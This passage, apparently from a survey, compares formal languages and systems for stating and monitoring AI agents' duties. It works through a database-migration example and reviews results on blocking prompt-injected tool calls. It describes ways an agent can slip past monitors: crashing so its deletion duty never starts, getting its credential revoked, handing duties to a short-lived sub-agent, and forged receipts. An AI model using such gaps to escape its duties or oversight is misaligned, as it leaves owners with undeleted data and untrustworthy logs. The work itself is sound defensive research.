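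Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded runs of 22 models that had been exposed to malicious instructions hidden in emails and search results. In these replays, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, so there was nothing to block. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a block. On 571 other recorded runs, ContrAgent identified 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

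The last test covered 4,464 recorded customer-service conversations and 37 rules. Claude 3.7 achieved the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but never without violating at least one rule. In almost all of its successful conversations, it broke the same rule, a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the model completed 59%, 26% and 19% of the tasks in the three domains with no violations in any attempt. A monitor that only counts violations would treat this procedural breach as equal to an unauthorised refund.

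Most of these results concern calls that an agent shouldn't make, or should make only after another call. None of them isolates duties that arise from an action the agent has already taken.

### Budgets and time limits

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, are mainly concerned with agents that never stop. They cite a case from 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

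- I and O describe the inputs and outputs.
- S lists the tools and skills the agent may use.
- R sets budgets, for example for tokens (the units of text a model processes), searches or money.
- T gives a start time and a maximum duration.
- Φ contains the success criteria, each with a weight.
- Ψ lists the conditions that end the contract.

An active contract ends in one of four states. It is *fulfilled* if the agent meets enough of the success criteria, *violated* if it exhausts a budget, *expired* if it runs out of time, and *terminated* if someone cancels it. Ye and Tan interpret the budgets as prohibitions and the success criteria as obligations.

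The weights make this interpretation doubtful, because the contract is fulfilled when the weights of the criteria the agent has met reach a threshold θ. If making a payment has weight 0.7, filing the report has weight 0.3, and θ is 0.7, an agent that pays but never files fulfils the contract. A mandatory duty therefore needs to be a necessary condition for success, whatever its weight.

The definitions also conflict when an agent uses exactly its full budget. An agent may use up to the full amount, but the contract becomes violated as soon as usage reaches that amount. An agent that has three rounds and succeeds in the third therefore meets the conditions for both "fulfilled" and "violated", and the rules don't specify which takes priority.

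When an agent exhausts a budget, the system stops it. Ye and Tan argue that sanctions make no sense for agents that exist only for one task, and instead record the failure and attribute it to the allocation of the budget. Stopping the agent prevents further spending but also keeps it from carrying out any remaining duties. If a payments agent runs out of tokens after making a payment but before reporting it, nobody files the report. The contract would need a reserve for unfinished duties, or a rule that passes them to another agent or a person.

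In the largest of Ye and Tan's four experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The contract limited the agents to 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem. Without it, they had unlimited tokens and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, which isn't a statistically significant difference, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of this size. Agents under contract also saw how much of their budget they had used, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this information from that of the limits.

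In the second experiment, three agents researched 50 topics with a shared budget. Their individual budgets never added up to more than the total, which is unsurprising because the system checks the sum when it allocates them. A more informative result is that one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it. The system receives exact token counts only after each model call ends, so it can prevent the next call but can't interrupt one that is exceeding the limit.

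The other two experiments were smaller tests of time and quality limits. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while those with 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning solved 86%. On 24 tasks about crisis communication, agents with a contract used 23% fewer tokens. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, but it succeeded on the same task with a contract.

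### A proof for every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) aims to make breaches impossible. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which runs a tool call only if it comes with a correct mathematical proof that the call respects the contract. The agent has to find the proof, which is harder than checking it, as the Airlock does.

The Airlock itself formulates the statement that the agent must prove. The agent may see only part of the current state, so the statement covers every state that is consistent with what it sees, in which the contract is active and its constraints hold. For each of these states, the agent must prove two things about a model of the tool:

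1. The model allows at least one state during the call.
2. Every state that the model allows during the call satisfies the constraints.

Without the first condition, the second would be trivially true whenever the model allowed no states, and the Airlock would run a call that the model contains no information about.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds a separate fee of €300 until the work is done. Part of the session runs as follows:

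| Agent's call | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | rejected, no rating on record |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | rating of 5 |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | rating of 8 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for €900 | booked |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | rejected, not the consulate |
| Claim the fee before the visa arrives | rejected, goal not reached |
| Claim the fee with all nights booked and the visa granted | €300 paid |

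Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout the contract even if the agent is malicious, and they checked the proofs with Lean. The Airlock therefore doesn't need to detect that the agent favours a partner hotel or that the email is fraudulent. The guarantee depends on accurate models of the tools and covers only what the contract specifies. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and its rating counts as correct, so the family can be sure that the recorded rating is at least 7 but not that the hotel is good.

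The contract expires 30 days after signing. With B for the constraints on the trip, t for the time and d for the deadline, the full constraint is:

(B and t ≤ d) or the contract is no longer ongoing

The Airlock repeatedly checks whether waiting longer could leave too little time to close the contract. If so, it ends the contract before the deadline and refunds the €300. The constraint therefore holds even if the agent has done nothing for 30 days.

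This works because the agent has no obligation to arrange the trip. The budget, passport and hotel rules are prohibitions, which the Airlock can enforce by blocking calls. The completed trip is only a condition for payment, so an agent that does nothing loses its fee but violates no rule. To enforce a duty such as filing a report within 15 days, the Airlock would have to file the report itself, like the enforcer that sends a data-breach notice before the deadline. The parties could write this into the contract, since the Airlock's control program can take corrective actions.

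They should do the same for the family's bookings. If the agent has committed €1,800 to hotels and the consulate then refuses the visa, the Airlock returns only the €300 fee. The family still has hotel bookings for three nights in a country it can't enter, unless the contract also requires the Airlock to cancel them while cancellation is free.

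## An AI agent's duties after starting a task, written out and tested

Writing the same duties in five of these languages makes their gaps easier to see. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a credential that is valid for two hours, so that it can move a customer database to a new server. The agent makes a working copy along the way. The company, called the owner below, sets these terms:

1. While the task is running, the agent must not touch records outside its scope.
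2. Within 10 minutes of finishing or aborting, it must delete its working copy.
3. If it misses that deadline, it must tell the owner within 5 more minutes, and it still owes the deletion.
4. If it doesn't tell the owner in time either, a supervising service must revoke the credential.

Clause 4 has no deadline, so no log could show that the supervisor had broken it. The encodings therefore give the supervisor 2 minutes.

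All five encodings are original and use constructs from the languages' papers or documentation. The verdicts come from applying the definitions by hand, not from running software.

### The encodings

In Formal Contract Language (FCL), two rules cover all four clauses:

```
F1: start ⇒ [OM]¬outside
F2: ended ⇒ [OANPP]¬copy ⊗ [OANPNP]told ⊗ [OANPNP]revoked
```

Here `outside` means the agent is touching a record outside its scope, and `copy` means a working copy exists. The duty is written as "no copy exists" because an agent may well clean up before it reports finishing. If it deletes the copy at 10:39 and logs the end at 10:40, State already contains ¬copy when the duty begins, so the agent fulfils the duty at once.

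Marking ¬copy as perdurant means that the agent must still delete the copy after missing the deadline. The time limits have to come from the trace, which needs entries for the moments when the 10, 5 and 2 minutes run out. F1 also needs one of FCL's mechanisms for ending an obligation, so that the ban ends when the task does. Like other chains, F2 doesn't specify who bears its obligations, so it doesn't show that the supervisor is responsible for revoking the credential.

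Metric temporal logic can state the time limits. In the keyword notation used for the data-breach notice, with limits in minutes, the clauses become:

```
has_copy(t) = (NOT delete(t)) SINCE copy(t)
late(t)     = end(t) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,10] NOT has_copy(t)
silent(t)   = late(t) AND NOT EVENTUALLY(10,15] tell(t)

M1: ALWAYS FORALL t. ((NOT end(t)) SINCE start(t)) IMPLIES NOT outside(t)
M2: ALWAYS FORALL t. NOT late(t)
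M3: ALWAYS FORALL t. NOT silent(t)
M4: ALWAYS FORALL t. silent(t) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY(15,17] revoke(t)
M5: ALWAYS FORALL t. end(t) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY NOT has_copy(t)
```

The variable t stands for a task. "p SINCE q" means that q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every time-point after that, so `has_copy(t)` is true from when the agent makes the copy until it deletes it. M5 expresses that an agent that misses the deadline must still delete the copy, but no finite log can violate M5.

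M3 is stricter than it should be. If the agent realises at minute 8 that it will be late and tells the owner immediately, the warning doesn't count because the interval starts after minute 10. Changing (10,15] to [0,15] would fix this. The formulas also don't specify who bears each obligation, so M4 requires only that somebody revoke the credential.

Symboleo names a debtor and a creditor for every duty:

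```
scope:   O(agent, owner, true, not(HappensBefore(outside, ended)))
delete:  Happens(ended) -> O(agent, owner, true,
           HappensBefore(deleted, Date.add(ended, 10, minutes)))
remains: Happens(Violated(obligations.delete)) ->
           O(agent, owner, true, Happens(deleted))
tell:    Happens(Violated(obligations.delete)) -> O(agent, owner, true,
           HappensBefore(told, Date.add(ended, 15, minutes)))
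revoke:  Happens(Violated(obligations.tell)) -> O(supervisor, owner, true,
           HappensBefore(revoked, Date.add(ended, 17, minutes)))
```

The *Symboleo IDE* documentation shows that a violation can trigger a power. The encoding assumes that a violation can trigger an obligation in the same way, and that `Date.add` accepts minutes. Symboleo has no perdurant obligations, which stay in force after they are violated, so the encoding uses a separate obligation, `remains`, to require the late deletion.

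ODRL has no plain way to state "within 10 minutes of the end". W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) lists the terms a constraint can use. `dateTime` needs a fixed date. `event` can place an action before, during or after an event, but not within a certain time of it, and `elapsedTime` limits how long the action itself may take. `delayPeriod` comes closest because the delay can be counted from an event, but W3C recommends it only for exact or minimum delays. An ODRL profile (an agreed extension of the language) could add a term for maximum delays.

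Anyone writing a time limit would have to be careful with the notation. In W3C's example, a delay of 60 minutes appears as `P60M`, which means 60 months in the format W3C requires. The correct form is `PT60M`. If a ten-minute limit for deleting the customer data were written as `P10M`, the agent would have ten months.

Without a profile, the owner has to issue a new policy when the task ends, with the times already calculated. For a task that ends at 10:40, its rules are:

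```
"prohibition": [{ "action": "use", "target": "recordsOutsideScope" }],
"obligation": [{
  "action": "delete", "target": "workingCopy",
  "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "lteq",
                   "rightOperand": "2027-02-01T10:50:00Z" }],
  "consequence": [{
    "action": "inform", "informedParty": "owner",
    "constraint": [{ "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "lteq",
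                     "rightOperand": "2027-02-01T10:55:00Z" }] }] }]
```

The prohibition also has to be in a policy issued at the start. Clause 4 is missing because a consequence can't have a consequence. If the revocation were a second consequence of the missed deletion, the supervisor would have to revoke the credential even when the agent had told the owner in time. A drafter could define the missed notice as an event and make the supervisor's duty begin after it, but another program would have to detect the event.

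Two of the vocabulary's definitions also cause problems. `delete` means removing all copies of an asset, so the working copy has to be an asset separate from the database. Otherwise the agent would have to delete the database it had just moved. `inform` means reporting that someone has performed an action, but this agent has to report that it has not performed one.

In Rei, the simplified rules are:

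```
Prohibition   actor: any agent   action: touch    constraint: record outside scope
Permission    actor: any agent   action: copy     constraint: record in scope
              provision: DeleteCopy
Permission    actor: any agent   action: delete   constraint: working copy
Obligation DeleteCopy
              actor: any agent   action: delete   obligedTo: owner
              comment: "within 10 minutes of the end of the task"
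```

Without the second permission, AgenticRei would refuse the deletion. Rei has no construct for the deadline, so it appears only in a comment. Joshi and colleagues put constraints on permissions, prohibitions and dispensations but on none of their obligations, so they give no example of one that depends on the breach of another. Clauses 3 and 4 would have to go into the obligation manager's code.

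### Three traces

In each trace the agent starts at 10:00 and makes its working copy at 10:05. The last column shows what a program could derive from the log entries.

| Trace | Time | Log entry | Duties in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 10:40 | task ends | delete by 10:50 |
| | 10:47 | agent deletes copy | none |
| Late | 10:40 | task ends | delete by 10:50 |
| | 10:50 | 10 minutes are up | delete (overdue), tell owner by 10:55 |
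| | 10:53 | agent tells owner | delete (overdue) |
| | 10:58 | agent deletes copy | none |
| Crash | 10:25 | no entry, agent crashes | stay in scope |
| | 11:30 | routine backup | stay in scope |

The five encodings give these verdicts:

| Language | On time | Late | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCL | strongly compliant | weakly compliant | no violation |
| Metric temporal logic | no violation | M2 violated, M3 and M5 met | no violation |
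| Symboleo | `delete` fulfilled | `delete` violated, `tell` and `remains` fulfilled | `delete` never created |
| ODRL | fulfilled | fulfilled, if the evaluator accepts a late deletion | no duty to delete |
| Rei | duty on record, no verdict | duty on record, no verdict | duty on record, no verdict |

The late trace is weakly compliant in FCL because the notice is a reparation in the chain, as the report of a data leak was. An agent that told the owner at 10:53 and never deleted the copy would also be weakly compliant. If the notice were in a separate rule, the late trace would fail, as the late acknowledgement of a complaint did.

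### An ending that nobody logs

The last column is more worrying. If aborting includes crashing, the agent should have deleted its copy by 10:35 and sent the notice by 10:40, and the supervisor should have revoked the credential by 10:42. None of this happened, yet checking finds no violation in any of the languages. In four of the encodings, the duty to delete depends on the task's end being logged, and only the agent logs it. An agent that crashes and never deletes its copy therefore gets a better result than one that deletes it eight minutes late.

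One solution is for the agent to send a signal every minute and for the supervisor to log the task as aborted after five minutes of silence. The crash at 10:25 then leads to an entry at 10:30, and the deadlines become 10:40, 10:45 and 10:47. However, an agent may also be silent because it is processing a large table. The false entry would then end the ban in F1 and M1, and the agent could touch any record without a violation. The ban should therefore last until the credential expires or the supervisor revokes it.

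The duty can also begin with an event that is already in the log. The Rei encoding does this, because the duty to delete arises when AgenticRei permits the copying. In metric temporal logic, an additional formula could be:

```
M6: ALWAYS FORALL t. copy(t) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,130] delete(t)
```

The credential is valid for 120 minutes and the agent has another 10 to delete the copy, so a run that meets clause 2 can't violate M6 as long as the task ends before the credential expires. In the crash trace, a monitor with a clock would report a violation at 12:15. The report would come late, but it wouldn't depend on any signal from the agent. It seems best to use both, checking for missing signals to detect failures quickly and M6 to catch any that this check misses.

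Governatori's method evaluates duties only at logged events, so even a correct rule would have no effect between the crash and the backup at 11:30.

### A bearer that no longer exists

Suppose the supervisor logs the abort at 10:30 and revokes the credential at 10:46. The crashed agent has neither deleted the copy nor told the owner. In metric temporal logic, M2 and M3 are violated, M4 is met and M5 is not yet decided.

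Under FCL, this trace is "weakly compliant" because the revocation repairs the missed notice and, in turn, the missed deletion. Yet a copy of the customer data still exists, and nobody has told the owner. The trace correctly fails under the stricter definition of a repaired violation.

In the chain, something the supervisor did also counts as done by the agent. In Symboleo the agent and the supervisor have separate obligations, so the agent has violated two and the supervisor has fulfilled one. Revoking the credential is better seen as a way to limit further harm than as a reparation, so it should be in a separate rule in FCL.

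In Symboleo, `remains` is still in effect after the crash, but its debtor can no longer act. A more sensible specification would name the company that runs the agent as the debtor and let the agent act on its behalf. A replacement agent could then fulfil the duty. The formulas in metric temporal logic already allow this because they refer to the task and not to the agent. If they required the same agent to do both the copying and the deleting, the replacement's deletion wouldn't count.

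A replacement may still be unable to delete the copy, because clause 4 takes away the access that clause 3 requires. The W3C standard requires a party with a duty to be able to perform it, but doesn't specify what happens to the duty if the party later loses that ability. The encodings don't reveal the conflict either, because none of them records that deletion needs a credential. If the Symboleo specification did record this, a model checker could test whether deletion is still possible from every state in which the agent owes it. The counterexample would be a trace in which the supervisor revokes the credential.

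Two of the languages have constructs for this situation. A dispensation in Rei could release the agent from the duty once it has lost access, but the copy would still exist, and an agent could escape its duty by getting its credential revoked. Symboleo can suspend the duty instead:

```
pause: Happens(revoked) -> P(supervisor, agent, true,
         Suspended(obligations.remains))
```

A second power could resume the duty when the replacement receives a new credential. A simpler solution is to change clause 4 so that the supervisor either deletes the copy itself or replaces the credential with one that permits only deletion.

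### Duties passed to sub-agents

Suppose the agent gives half the tables to a sub-agent, which makes its own working copy. `has_copy(t)` becomes false as soon as either of them deletes a copy, so if the main agent deletes its copy first, the sub-agent's copy goes undetected. Each copy therefore needs its own identifier c, and M2 has to cover every c. The Rei encoding works better here because its rules apply to any agent. If the sub-agent's calls also go through AgenticRei, the sub-agent receives its own duty when it makes its copy.

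If the sub-agent then fails to delete its copy, the rules must specify who is responsible. *Subcontracting, Assignment, and Substitution for Legal Contracts in Symboleo* adds operations for changing the parties to a duty while a contract is running, and defines a syntax and formal rules for each. It gives construction and transport contracts as examples that need these operations. In law, a party that subcontracts a duty usually remains liable for it, whereas *novation* replaces the original party with a new one.

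*Subcontracting, Assignment, and Substitution* covers both subcontracting and novation. Subcontracting seems the safer default for AI agents, because novation could let an agent get rid of a duty by passing it to a sub-agent that shuts down a second later. The owner can rule out such transfers in Symboleo with the constraint `CannotBeAssigned(delete)`. The agent could still share the data it must delete, so the owner also needs a rule about further copies.

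ODRL's `nextPolicy` action grants a third party a specified policy for its own use of an asset. The owner could use it to let the agent share the tables with a sub-agent only under a policy that contains the same duty to delete. The sub-agent's deadline should be earlier than the main agent's, for example 5 minutes after the end of the main task, so that the main agent has time to check that the sub-agent's copy is gone.

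### Evidence of discharge

Every verdict above assumes that the log is accurate. But if the agent writes the entry "copy deleted", this is only its own claim, and its call to the storage service may have failed. Better evidence comes from systems that the agent doesn't control:

| Duty | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in scope | the database's access log | what the agent did with data it had already copied |
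| Delete the copy | a record from the storage service | whether other copies exist |
| Tell the owner | a receipt from the owner's system | whether anyone read the message |
| Revoke the credential | a record from the service that issued it | whether connections already open have closed |

The signed certificates that Joshi and colleagues plan to use suit the notice, since the owner's system can sign a receipt. They expect this to work between organisations too, as long as both trust the same root authority for signatures. Their prototype only compares the issuer named in a credential with a list of trusted issuers and doesn't yet check signatures, so a forged receipt naming a trusted issuer would pass.

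AgenticRei's audit log helps an auditor establish which rules applied at the time. Each entry contains a hash of the policy, a short code that changes whenever the policy does. AgenticRei only adds entries to the log, but someone with direct access to the file could change it without an auditor being able to tell.

Deletion is the hardest duty to prove because it requires evidence that something no longer exists. A practical approach would be to keep the working copy encrypted and leave the key with the supervisor. The supervisor could then make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key, and would know that it had destroyed it. This would work even after a crash, because the supervisor wouldn't need the agent or its credential. Destroying the key wouldn't help with data that the agent had decrypted and stored elsewhere.

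### Working out the duties in advance

An agent could avoid some of these problems by working out what it will owe before it starts. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) presents a logic for this purpose. In the situation calculus, a *situation* is a sequence of actions starting from an initial situation S₀, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. An *obligation-producing action* creates a duty for the agent that performs it. For example, unlocking a door creates a duty to have it locked again.

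Obligation works as in standard deontic logic, with situations in place of possible worlds. Kalala and colleagues state three properties of their logic:

- Creation: after an obligation-producing action, the statement associated with it is obligatory.
- Persistence: a duty continues after any action that leaves its content false.
- Stoppage: a duty ends after an action that leaves its content true.

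In the database task, let copying create the duty that no working copy exists. The agent can then go through its plan before doing anything:

| Planned action | Does it owe the deletion afterwards? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| start | no | starting creates no duty |
| copy | yes | creation |
| transfer records | yes | persistence |
| finish | yes | persistence |
| delete | no | stoppage |

The table shows that a plan ending with "finish" leaves a duty open. The duty also stays open if a crash replaces "finish", because a crash doesn't remove the copy. If the modeller had made "finish" the action that creates the duty, the agent would have had no duty after a crash, which is the same gap the crash trace revealed.

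Kalala and colleagues answer such questions automatically with *regression*, which removes the last action from the plan and rewrites the question so that it has the same answer one step earlier. This is repeated until the question concerns only S₀. As printed, the rewriting rule for actions that create obligations seems too weak, because it counts a statement as obligatory if some next action would make it true. After copying the database, the agent would also have to notify the owner, simply because it could. The rule should require the statement to be true after every next action that leaves no copy in existence.

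Stoppage suits achievement obligations, but it would end the ban on touching other records after the agent's first action within its scope, because the ban's content would then be true. In the door example, the axioms still count an unlocked door as locked until someone presses the button that opens it, so an agent that unlocks the door and walks away is released from its duty. The database task avoids this problem only if the axioms state that copying makes "no working copy exists" false.

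Actions in this logic can have times, but duties have no deadlines. Kalala and colleagues leave violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work, so an agent could foresee the deletion but not the notice or the revocation. It could still check the deletion against the times in its plan. If it expects to finish at 11:55 and its credential expires at 12:00, it will have access for only five of the ten minutes that clause 2 allows for the deletion. The agent could then ask for a credential that lasts longer before it copies anything.
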